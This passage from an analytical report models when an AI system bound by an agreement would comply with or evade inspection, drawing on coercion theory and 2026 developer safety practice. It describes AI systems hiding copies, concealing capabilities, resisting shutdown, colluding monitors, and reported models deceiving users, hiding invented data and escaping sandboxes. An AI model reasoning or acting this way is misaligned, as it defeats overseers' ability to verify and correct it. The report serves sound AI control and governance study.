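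A demand for proof that an AI system cannot meet can lead to conflict because it removes the system's reason to comply. Whether anyone then fights also depends on how severe the punishment is and how fast the balance of power is changing.

### When it stops paying to comply

The following model is this report's own. Suppose a compliant system satisfies the inspectors with probability *q*, and a violator with probability *r*. An accepted system keeps the data centres, which is worth *b* to it, and an accepted violator gains a further *g*. A punished system loses *L*, but a violator can prepare for punishment, perhaps by hiding a copy elsewhere, and then loses only *L* − *h*.

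A compliant system can expect *qb* − (1 − *q*)*L*. A violator can expect *r*(*b* + *g*) − (1 − *r*)(*L* − *h*). Compliance therefore pays at least as well as violation only if

(*q* − *r*)(*b* + *L*) ≥ *rg* + (1 − *r*)*h*.

The left side is what the system gains because honesty makes it more likely to pass. The right side is the benefit of an undetected violation and the protection of having prepared for punishment, both of which it gives up by being honest. Suppose *b* = 10, *L* = 50, *g* = 5 and *h* = 10.

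| Compliant systems that pass | Violators that pass | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 36 | 8.5 | Comply |
| 20% | 0% | 12 | 10 | Comply |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 | Violate |
| 95% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.3 | Violate |

With a good inspection, complying yields 4 on average and violating yields −23.5. If nobody can pass the inspection, complying yields −50 and violating yields −40, because the violator has at least prepared.

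A demand for proof can be very hard to meet without leading to conflict. When only 20% of compliant systems pass, a system still does better by being honest, because violators never pass. With these numbers, the incentive reverses only when a compliant system's chance of passing falls below one in six. An inspection that almost every system passes, compliant or not, also fails to reward honesty, but a system facing it would probably cheat quietly and have no need to fight.

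A harsher penalty cannot help when *q* equals *r*, because the left side is then zero whatever *L* is. If nobody can pass and the penalty rises from 50 to 500, complying leads to a loss of 500 and violating to a loss of 490. The harsher penalty may even strengthen the incentive to violate. If preparation saves a fifth of any penalty instead of a fixed 10, the advantage of violating grows from 10 to 100. Pauly gives a similar example from criminal justice in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. If robbery carried the death penalty, more robbers might murder their victims, since they would already face the worst punishment.

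The model assumes that the system cares only about these payoffs. A system that valued keeping its word might comply even if it lost 50 by doing so. The model also shows only that violating beats complying. For conflict to follow, the system must think resistance would hurt it less than punishment, or the humans must think a strike would hurt them less than waiting.

### Why a threat needs a promise

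The economist Thomas Schelling described the underlying problem in the 1960s. In the profile *Reid Pauly* (Edel-Hänni, 2018), Pauly explains that someone who shouts "Stop or I'll shoot" also implies a promise not to shoot if the other person stops. The think tank Defense Priorities, citing Schelling, adds that a threat without this implied promise may provoke the act it was meant to deter.

In the model, the threat is conditional only to the extent that *q* is greater than *r*. An assurance from humans can therefore be worthless even if it is sincere. The company may intend to leave every compliant system in charge, but a system gains nothing from this if the inspectors cannot tell that it complied.

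The target of a threat also often doubts that it will be spared if it complies. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the **assurance dilemma**, in which steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. For example, a company that builds a switch to erase its AI system within seconds makes its threat credible, but also makes it easier to erase a system that did nothing wrong. According to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, whether a target believes such a promise depends on the threatening side's power and its reputation for restraint.

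The criminals behind the 2017 WannaCry attack made a severe threat but gave almost no assurance that they would restore victims' files in return for payment. They locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each computer. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid. Some of the rest may have had backups, but others doubted that paying would get their files back, and the attackers in fact made little effort to restore them.

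Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is the strongest case Pauly offers for a link between impossible demands and conflict. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil and cut off the supply to stop Japanese expansion. When Japan offered concessions that autumn, President Roosevelt added two conditions, and in late November he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did and would steadily weaken their country, and they attacked a much stronger opponent. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion fully explains a war started by a fanatical, militaristic government.

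Saddam Hussein also decided that compliance would never end the sanctions, but he mostly responded by refusing to cooperate, whereas Japan attacked. One difference is that Japan was running out of oil, so it lost more by waiting. An AI system that expects the company to retrain it next month is closer to Japan's position than one that expects to stay disconnected but intact.

Pauly's opening chapter, *When Do Threats Work?*, gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies, each with a remedy. All three could arise in the data centres:

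- **One penalty may cover several demands.** If the company threatens to take the buildings over missing logs, late repairs and forbidden copies alike, satisfying it about the copies gains the system little. The company could attach a separate penalty to each.
- **Someone else may punish the target.** The company may keep its promise while the system's developer retrains it or a government shuts it down. The company would need their agreement before it could promise much.
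- **A confession may lead to new demands.** The inspectors could first tell the system what they already know, so that it would lose less by admitting it. But this would also tell a violator what they had missed.

In 2003 the United States and Britain used the last of these remedies with Libya. They privately showed Muammar Gaddafi's government their intelligence about its nuclear suppliers, so it knew that admitting to its nuclear programme would reveal little, and Gaddafi gave the programme up. Pauly takes the deal as evidence that an assurance can work without being perfectly credible, because a target will accept some risk to avoid a severe punishment. However, an AI system trained on the public record would also know that American and British air power helped to overthrow Gaddafi eight years after the deal.

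### Why humans might strike without clear evidence

So far, the problem has been that the target doubts those threatening it. Political scientists have also found that war can start even when the threatening side acts in good faith.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm, not from economic growth. In their model, if rivals can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace prevails. If they cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its weapons as a fait accompli. Rivals who know this may attack "even without conclusive evidence of militarization".

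Debs and Monteiro write about states, but training a successor in secret could shift power in the same way. Suppose humans would lose 100 units of value by shutting the AI system down by force, and 1,000 if it had a hidden successor and they didn't strike first. If a strike is certain to work, striking has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a successor is above 10%. At the inspectors' 20%, humans would therefore strike, and in four out of five such cases the system they attacked would have trained no successor.

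The system might believe every promise the humans made and still suffer this attack, because the humans would be acting on what they could not see. To prevent that, humans would need better evidence about the particular change they fear, not more generous promises. Outside meters might let them rule out a large successor, even if they could not rule out a stored copy. A copy makes the system harder to shut down but no cleverer.

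In Iraq's case, *Sanctions with Inspectors* emphasizes the American failure to promise restraint more than Saddam's inability to promise that he would not rearm. In principle, both explanations can apply to the same conflict. An AI system may prepare to resist because it distrusts the humans, and the humans may then strike because they cannot see what it is preparing.

Uncertainty can also favour peace. Models of preventive war usually assume that both sides know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that shifts in power still cause some wars, but fewer than the older models predict. A company that does not know whether its AI system will be much stronger next year has a weaker reason to act against it today than a company that is sure it will be.

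### Bargaining with a system that is getting stronger

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the proposal for AI rights, applies theories of this kind to humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He starts from the fact that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a division that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose a war between humans and an AI system would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from fighting, so any agreement that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

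Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win a conflict. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and expects to get 56% of what is at stake by fighting, no division can give both of them that much. Goldstein calls this an information failure and expects it to be unusually likely between humans and AI. Test scores for AI models do not translate into chances of victory, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Humans might be overconfident because they assume that AI systems will always be docile.

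A demand for proof that the system cannot meet could make conflict more likely. Inspectors who cannot tell whether the system has a hidden copy also cannot tell how hard the system would be to defeat. The system may overestimate its chances of resisting a shutdown, since it has never tried.

Goldstein's other main concern is a shift in power. Suppose the resources are worth 1 this year and 1 next year, the winner of a war keeps them for both years, and a war destroys 20% each year. Humans have an 80% chance of winning now but only 5% next year.

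If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. If they wait, the system could expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from fighting next year, so it would leave them at most 0.24. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would get at most 1.24 in total, which is less than they can expect from fighting now.

Both sides would prefer a binding agreement that gave humans 70% in each year. Humans would get 1.4, and the system would get 0.6 instead of the 0.32 it could expect from a war now. But next year the system would have a strong reason to break the agreement, because its share would be 0.3 and it could expect 0.76 from fighting.

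The system in the data centres could prove beyond doubt that it has made no copies and trained no successor, and humans could still fear what it will be able to do next year. Proof of its conduct so far does not guarantee how it will act once it is more capable. Fear of its future abilities therefore remains a cause of conflict even if the system can meet the burden of proof.

The size and speed of the shift matter. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 60%, they could expect up to 0.68 next year and would have no reason to attack now. Goldstein cites work by James Fearon, which found that bargaining can still prevent war when power changes gradually. Goldstein worries that AI capabilities might instead grow in sudden jumps, and proposes capping their growth and stopping AI systems from improving one another. Humans already control some of that growth. The company decides whether to install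 more chips, so it can slow the shift without attacking.

The cap would itself be hard to negotiate. An AI system that wants to achieve its goals has reason to improve itself and to resist an off-switch. Goldstein points out that a compromise on either point changes the balance of power and so affects every later negotiation. The data-centre agreement forbids a successor, so it already includes a term on the most difficult issue.

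*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals by promising not to trample them if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper finds this very difficult if the rivals are confident that the United States will gain such an advantage and use it against them. If they are unsure, the promise only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would start a war. The paper does not discuss promises by AI systems, but an AI system might likewise reassure humans who are unsure about its future strength.

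Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Humans who step on an ant-hill do not bargain with the ants, because fighting them takes almost no effort. The data-centre system is more capable than the company's staff, but it may still be much less powerful than the company, the police and the army together, and the bargaining model applies as long as that is true.

### What can interrupt the slide into conflict

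*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* has a useful way to describe the options.

This 2026 paper models the confrontation as a game in which humans either trust an AI system or try to shut it down first, and the system either cooperates or fights. When the system has little to gain from a confrontation, there are two stable outcomes, and whether both sides hold back or both attack depends on what each expects the other to do. When the system's net incentive to confront humans is zero or more, conflict is the only stable outcome. That incentive grows when the system expects humans to strike, so how humans respond to missing proof can change whether holding back is a stable outcome.

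Milder penalties reduce the system's incentive to prepare for a fight, even if the demand for proof remains impossible to meet. In the earlier model in which nobody can pass, suppose that preparing reduces any penalty by a quarter but brings a fixed loss of 2.5. If the penalty is 50, preparing reduces it by 12.5, for a net gain of 10. If the penalty is 4, preparing reduces it by only 1, for a net loss of 1.5, so the system has no reason to prepare.

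Milder penalties do less to prevent violations. A compliant system and an unprepared violator both lose 4, so the system still gains nothing by being honest. If the benefit of a violation outlasts the penalty, as a hidden copy would outlast a week's disconnection, the system still gains 5 by cheating. The company would also need physical limits on outgoing data.

Those limits could also make good behaviour more informative. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a rising state and a declining state that can partly contain its rival without going to war. Containment reduces what a hostile rising state gains by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. This can prevent a war even when the shift in power is large. Similarly, if the company keeps its data limits in place however well the AI system behaves, a system that is violating its agreement gains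 less by pretending to behave well.

Humans can **set the terms of relief in advance**. For example, they can promise to restore the system's outside connections once it keeps a second set of logs, which gives the system a task it can complete. In the model, nearly all honest systems can pass this test, while none can pass the one it replaces. A system that broke the agreement could pass it too, so humans should promise only to restore the connections, not to conclude that the system complied.

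The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied partly on promises of this kind. Iran negotiated a separation between the sanctions tied to its nuclear programme and those tied to its missiles and foreign policy, so it knew which ones a nuclear deal would end. The United States later withdrew, which shows that a written schedule provides little assurance if one side can abandon it without serious consequences.

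Goldstein also discusses how to limit a conflict that has already started. Human armies often stop at rivers or borders, or refrain from attacking cities because they have cities of their own to lose. An AI system may have no territory or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities, so there may be no obvious place for either side to stop. Drawing on the physicist Leo Szilard, Goldstein suggests publishing a list of penalties for hostile acts. The company could publish one for its own responses, so that the system would not mistake a week's disconnection for the start of a permanent shutdown.

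Third-party judges can stop the company from adding new demands after the system has met the old ones. They help only if the company has to obey them and the system believes the company will, because judges the company can overrule give little more assurance than the company's own word.

Using other AI systems as judges carries its own risk. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population in which aligned AI systems, whose goals match those of humans, leave some resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. In the model, misaligned systems die out only if their expected penalty exceeds the share that aligned systems give away.

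Suppose aligned systems leave humans 20% of the resources, and monitors catch 40% of misaligned systems and take 60% of what they have. The expected penalty is 24%, which is more than the 20% a system would gain by leaving humans nothing. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, misaligned monitors will not report other misaligned systems. Once more than about 17% of the population is misaligned, the expected penalty falls below 20% and the misaligned systems take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

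### Whether an AI system could believe a human promise

Most of these measures depend on the AI system trusting a human promise, and an AI system cannot normally sue if humans break one. Nardo proposes a way around this that uses existing law. The company would sign contracts with several people whom the AI system trusts. Each person would publicly recommend that AI systems work for the company. The company would owe each person a payment if the AI system kept its side of the deal and would spend the money acceptably.

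Each person would also promise to spend the money as the system asked. No court would enforce that promise, but a court could make the company pay, because the contract is between the company and a human. The system would therefore have to trust the people it had chosen, and trust courts to treat contracts with humans as they normally do, but it would not have to trust the company.

Readers of the proposal objected that a developer could show its AI system a fake contract, and that a system that sees only what the developer allows would struggle to tell. Nardo accepts this and thinks promises would be more believable to systems that can use the internet freely, because a video call with a known person is harder to fake than an email. But such systems are harder for humans to monitor. Other readers suggested putting the money in escrow, so that nobody is tempted to keep it, or having a foundation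 with trustees represent the system's interests. One worried that courts might take longer to settle a dispute than an AI system would take to seize control.

Another objection is that these deals give a manipulative AI system more ways to influence people. Researchers and public figures who feel they owe something to an AI system may become easier to pressure. This is a good reason to follow one reader's recommendation and delay payment until humans are confident they could detect a dangerous AI system. But the delay also makes the promise harder to believe.

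Developers have made their promises less credible by routinely deceiving AI models in safety tests. Alexa Pan, a Redwood Research employee who studies such deals, told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick their systems into revealing bad intentions, so the systems will be wary of any offer. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that developers mark real offers with a tag they never use in tests, and compensate models they deceive. That would give humans something like the reputation for restraint that Cebul and colleagues consider important between states, though a single misuse of the tag would be enough to damage it.

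There is little evidence that payment changes what AI models do. In the experiment with Claude 3 Opus, offering a donation affected the model's behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to a member of Anthropic's staff. The experiment tested only one model, which had no clear use for money, so the result is weak evidence about a system that has long-term goals and a better chance of pursuing them.

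Even a credible promise of payment has a limited effect if the payment depends on proof of compliance. A larger reward raises *b* in the model, but the formula multiplies *b* by (*q* − *r*). If nobody can prove compliance, an honest system and a violator have the same chance of getting the reward, so (*q* − *r*) is zero and a reward of any size gives no reason to comply. Promises would work better for conduct that humans can observe, such as handing over a record or reporting an unmonitored connection. Payment for confessions needs care, though, because, as Transformer points out, a system offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme to sell the evidence.

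### When humans can no longer enforce the burden

A burden of proof can influence an AI system only if humans can make the system worse off for failing to meet it. In the model, a system that violates the agreement and escapes may do better than one that humans accept. With *b* at 10 and *L* at 50, this happens when preparation is worth more than 60. Violating the agreement then has a higher payoff than complying, even if inspectors identify every violator and never accuse an honest system. Humans could still declare a breach, but that would not affect a system that acted only on these payoffs.

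Mohseni's analysis suggests how humans might reach this point. Humans have leverage over an AI system because it needs things they supply, such as labour and chips, and because they can damage it if negotiations fail. A system that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if their combined leverage exceeds the share of resources they need to stay that well off.

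Suppose humans need 20% of the resources. Without their help, the system would lose 15% of what it can produce, and it would lose another 10% in a conflict. The total of 25% is more than humans need, so an acceptable agreement may be possible. Now suppose the system becomes ten times as productive, human help still accounts for 15% of what it can produce, and humans can do only the same amount of damage as before. The system would then lose 1% in a conflict. The total falls to 16%, so the system no longer has a reason to leave humans the 20% they need.

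Mohseni assumes without proof that AI systems will need humans less as they become more capable. But people might keep finding new work that AI systems depend on, and a system with limited goals might leave humans alone because it has no use for what they own. The result shows why an agreement cannot rely on penalties that were large when the system was weaker, but it does not show that humans will lose their leverage.

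A stronger court might not solve the problem. Mohseni argues that if a law still binds AI systems after humans have lost their leverage, either another AI system or a constraint inside the system itself must be enforcing it. Humans would then depend on the enforcing system's goals or the constraint's reliability. The data-centre agreement might survive this loss of leverage, but its burden of proof would no longer protect anyone.

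Humans therefore have the best chance of enforcing the burden of proof before the system becomes too strong to punish. Mohseni recommends setting up ways to bind AI systems to future terms while humans can still halt the move to more capable systems, because terms agreed later will reflect the system's greater power. The company could require proof before it adds chips or gives the system control of another building. If the proof falls short, the company loses the benefits of expansion but keeps a system it can still control.

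The trigger for a halt matters too. Suppose humans stop any AI system they find to be highly capable. Mohseni shows that, if such systems are not too common and hiding ability is easy enough, all of them will hide it, including those that share human goals. For example, if continuing is worth 100 to a system and tests detect concealment 40% of the time, hiding gives it an expected value of 60, so it gains by hiding whenever the burden of doing so is less than 60. Since even systems that share human goals would hide their ability, humans could not treat concealment as evidence of bad intentions. Mohseni advises against basing a halt on capability alone and suggests that humans also track how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people. The company could count its own chips and check who controls the power supply without asking the AI system to reveal anything.

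## What developers now require before a model is trained or released

In the data-centre example, the company could demand proof before it gives its AI system more chips or another building. Leading AI developers have begun to do something similar. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training because they wanted better safeguards and more evidence that their models would behave.

In these cases, the developer has the burden of proof and the model is not a party to any agreement. The cases are therefore an imperfect guide to the data centres, but they show what developers accept as evidence and what developers do when that evidence is missing.

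### What OpenAI asks for before it trains a model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* mainly concerns release. It bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, such as hacking, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Only a model that reaches the higher "Critical" level also needs such safeguards during development. The weakness of focusing on release became clear in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

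OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

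*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. A safety case for a training run is harder to make because the system it will produce does not exist yet. Tests of the current model are only indirect evidence about the later one, so the case has to rely heavily on the developer's ability to notice problems and stop the run.

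The guidelines, as thezvi summarises them, ask staff to review the training tasks and graders. Staff also measure the model's alignment with what people intend, using tests that include worst-case stress tests, and look for signs that the model is gaming or recognising the tests. They plan how to contain and monitor the model, pause the run and return to an earlier version. The guidelines also ask for dissenting views and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

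thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to that list, and doubts that even full compliance would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. The same commentary wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model strategically gives up. That seems right, since otherwise a working safeguard would remove from the record the best evidence that the model needed one.

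Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a developer should train a model only if it can guarantee that the model will not interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the developer's problem. Under his rule, a developer with inconclusive evidence could not train the model.

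### Three stages and the reviews between them

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's employees, and another before it is released to the public.

During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet fully rely on the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment they run in. Employees then use the model for practical work with a wider range of tools, which can include the internet, company code and the messaging service Slack, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. From this point, OpenAI relies more on alignment and controls on the surrounding system, so it needs better evidence that the model behaves well.

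Reviewers at OpenAI judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice. They can also adjust their requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports. A model could then pass because of a competitor's release, without any new evidence about the model itself.

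OpenAI applies a much stricter rule to alarms. Automated monitors watch the models' activity and alert staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The default is therefore a mild response that staff can reverse.

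IT之家 reports that OpenAI's Control Room system can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built the system into the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects do not need to provide their own off-switches.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, before the month ended, cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and not always honest about which actions it had taken. She said it also exceeded its authorised scope more readily, continuing without asking the user and sometimes trying to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

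In November OpenAI cited the model as one it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Jain described positive evidence that the model had failed, though OpenAI's explanation could suggest that it merely lacked proof of safety. A policy of releasing every model unless testers found a serious fault could have led to the same decision. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a model when its tests go badly, but not what it would do if the tests were inconclusive.

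Failure is also much easier to establish than safety. If a model exceeds its authority in 5% of tasks, testers who run 59 randomly chosen tasks have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. They would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, and a model that recognised the tests could pass them all.

OpenAI's decision in August is a better example of a hold for lack of proof. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Help Net Security). The Hugging Face incident had prompted the caution, but nobody had found that this run would produce a dangerous model.

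Anthropic similarly moved the start of its next model's first and most expensive training stage from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether training starts because the evidence improved or because the company felt it could not wait any longer.

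OpenAI's September pause shows the value of outside review. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them got around its network restrictions. It resumed on 1 October with new safeguards. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that later in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

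### Who could block a model under the November proposals

On 30 November 2026 both companies proposed rules for the whole industry. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier, which are listed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test models and audit developers. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next generation. Each level of capability would have its own safety standards.

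A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models passed a new capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

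The proposals treat doubtful cases differently. The last column below is an inference from the conditions they set, and a statute could settle those cases another way.

| Proposal | When it holds a model back | Likely result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: testing and audits | The authority finds an unacceptable risk | The model goes ahead |
| Amodei: standards for each capability level | The model does not meet the standard for its level | The authority may block it |
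| Amodei: waiting period | Always, before it helps to improve a successor | The model waits, and the agency can extend the period |
| Altman and Brockman: capability thresholds | The developer has not demonstrated adequate safeguards | The developer should not pass the threshold |

Altman and Brockman are the clearest that the burden of proof falls on the developer, but Amodei says more about who would enforce it. He wants authorities to have the power to block training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's statement does not specify how its thresholds would be enforced or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

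OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to one-half, the perplexity falls to 2, so a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A developer that measured its own perplexity would therefore also control when it had to provide proof.

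Audits may not solve the problem of self-assessment either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Hatheway (2026) had argued in May, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight and that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge. Hatheway compares AI models with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under a framework that a public agency sets.

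### The charge that the rules protect incumbents

Other critics fear that the rules would have too much force. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies able to afford many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. He also complains that Amodei gives no thought to the motives of the officials who could shut a model down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning regulation shaped to suit itself. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times complained of "regulatory monopolies" after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September.

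According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public. That is only partly reassuring, because legislators can debate a principle in public and leave the technical standard to specialists, many of whom work for the leading companies. Limiting the rules to frontier developers would spare small firms, but a newcomer would face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor.

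The charge is strongest against standards that only the incumbents' methods can satisfy. It is weaker against the general idea that developers should show their models are safe, because incumbents would also lose time and revenue doing so. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss. In Iraq's case, one unconvinced government could keep sanctions in place indefinitely, and a regulator with a vague standard could similarly block a company it disliked. Amodei asks for clear procedures, which would help if they specified in advance what evidence would be enough.

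### What a model's own words can prove

Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on **monitorability**. OpenAI defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Much of the evidence comes from the model's **chain of thought**, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A model that reveals there that it plans to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

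The text can reveal misbehaviour that a user who sees only the final answer might miss. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during training and testing. In one case, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Models often followed such instructions to hide mistakes.

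A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is useful evidence when it isn't written for the people checking the model, just as recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings were useful because he wasn't addressing the inspectors. It loses much of that value if the model writes with a monitor in mind. Developers can cause this by accident. If training rewards reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still acting on them. Under OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, developers should therefore not train on the chain of thought.

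More capable models may also write down less of their reasoning. Brockman has warned that monitoring could become less effective as models do more computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has found that its models have already become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

A decline in monitorability also weakens other evidence. Apollo Research, one of the four outside organisations assessing OpenAI, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. thezvi quotes them: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim that models have not attempted subversion depends on monitors being able to detect it.

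Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is subversive, that a subversive model would make one attempt at subversion during internal use, and that monitors detect none. If monitors catch 90% of attempts, the chance that the model is subversive falls to about 2.4%. If they catch only 30%, it falls to about 15%. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence when monitors cannot follow a model's reasoning and so catch fewer attempts.

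### What carries over to an AI system that is a party

Some of these practices would suit the data-centre agreement. The company could pause an activity whenever its staff cannot clear an alert within half an hour. It could also build the off-switch into equipment that the AI system does not manage, although this is harder in data centres that the system already runs.

OpenAI did not need GPT-6.1 Astra's consent to cancel it, and would have lost some revenue and a few months' work if the cancellation had been a mistake. OpenAI therefore has good reason to apply a strict standard. But developers may not have the same power over an AI system that could resist, and a false alarm might start a fight, so OpenAI's experience is little guide to applying the same standard to such a system.

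The developers also judge evidence they produce themselves. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after others had reported them publicly, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The outside assessors should help, although thezvi thinks they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. In the data centres, the AI system would write many of the records but humans would judge them, so it could not simply approve its own case. The company might still be lenient if it earned a lot of money from leaving the system in charge.

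Finally, a developer can respond to failure by retraining the model. OpenAI hoped to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further reinforcement learning and later releases. If that training focuses on the tests the model failed, it may teach the model to pass them without making it more honest. An AI system that is party to an agreement may also be complying to avoid being retrained, which would give it a reason to hide the kind of deception that OpenAI's testers found in GPT-6.1 Astra.
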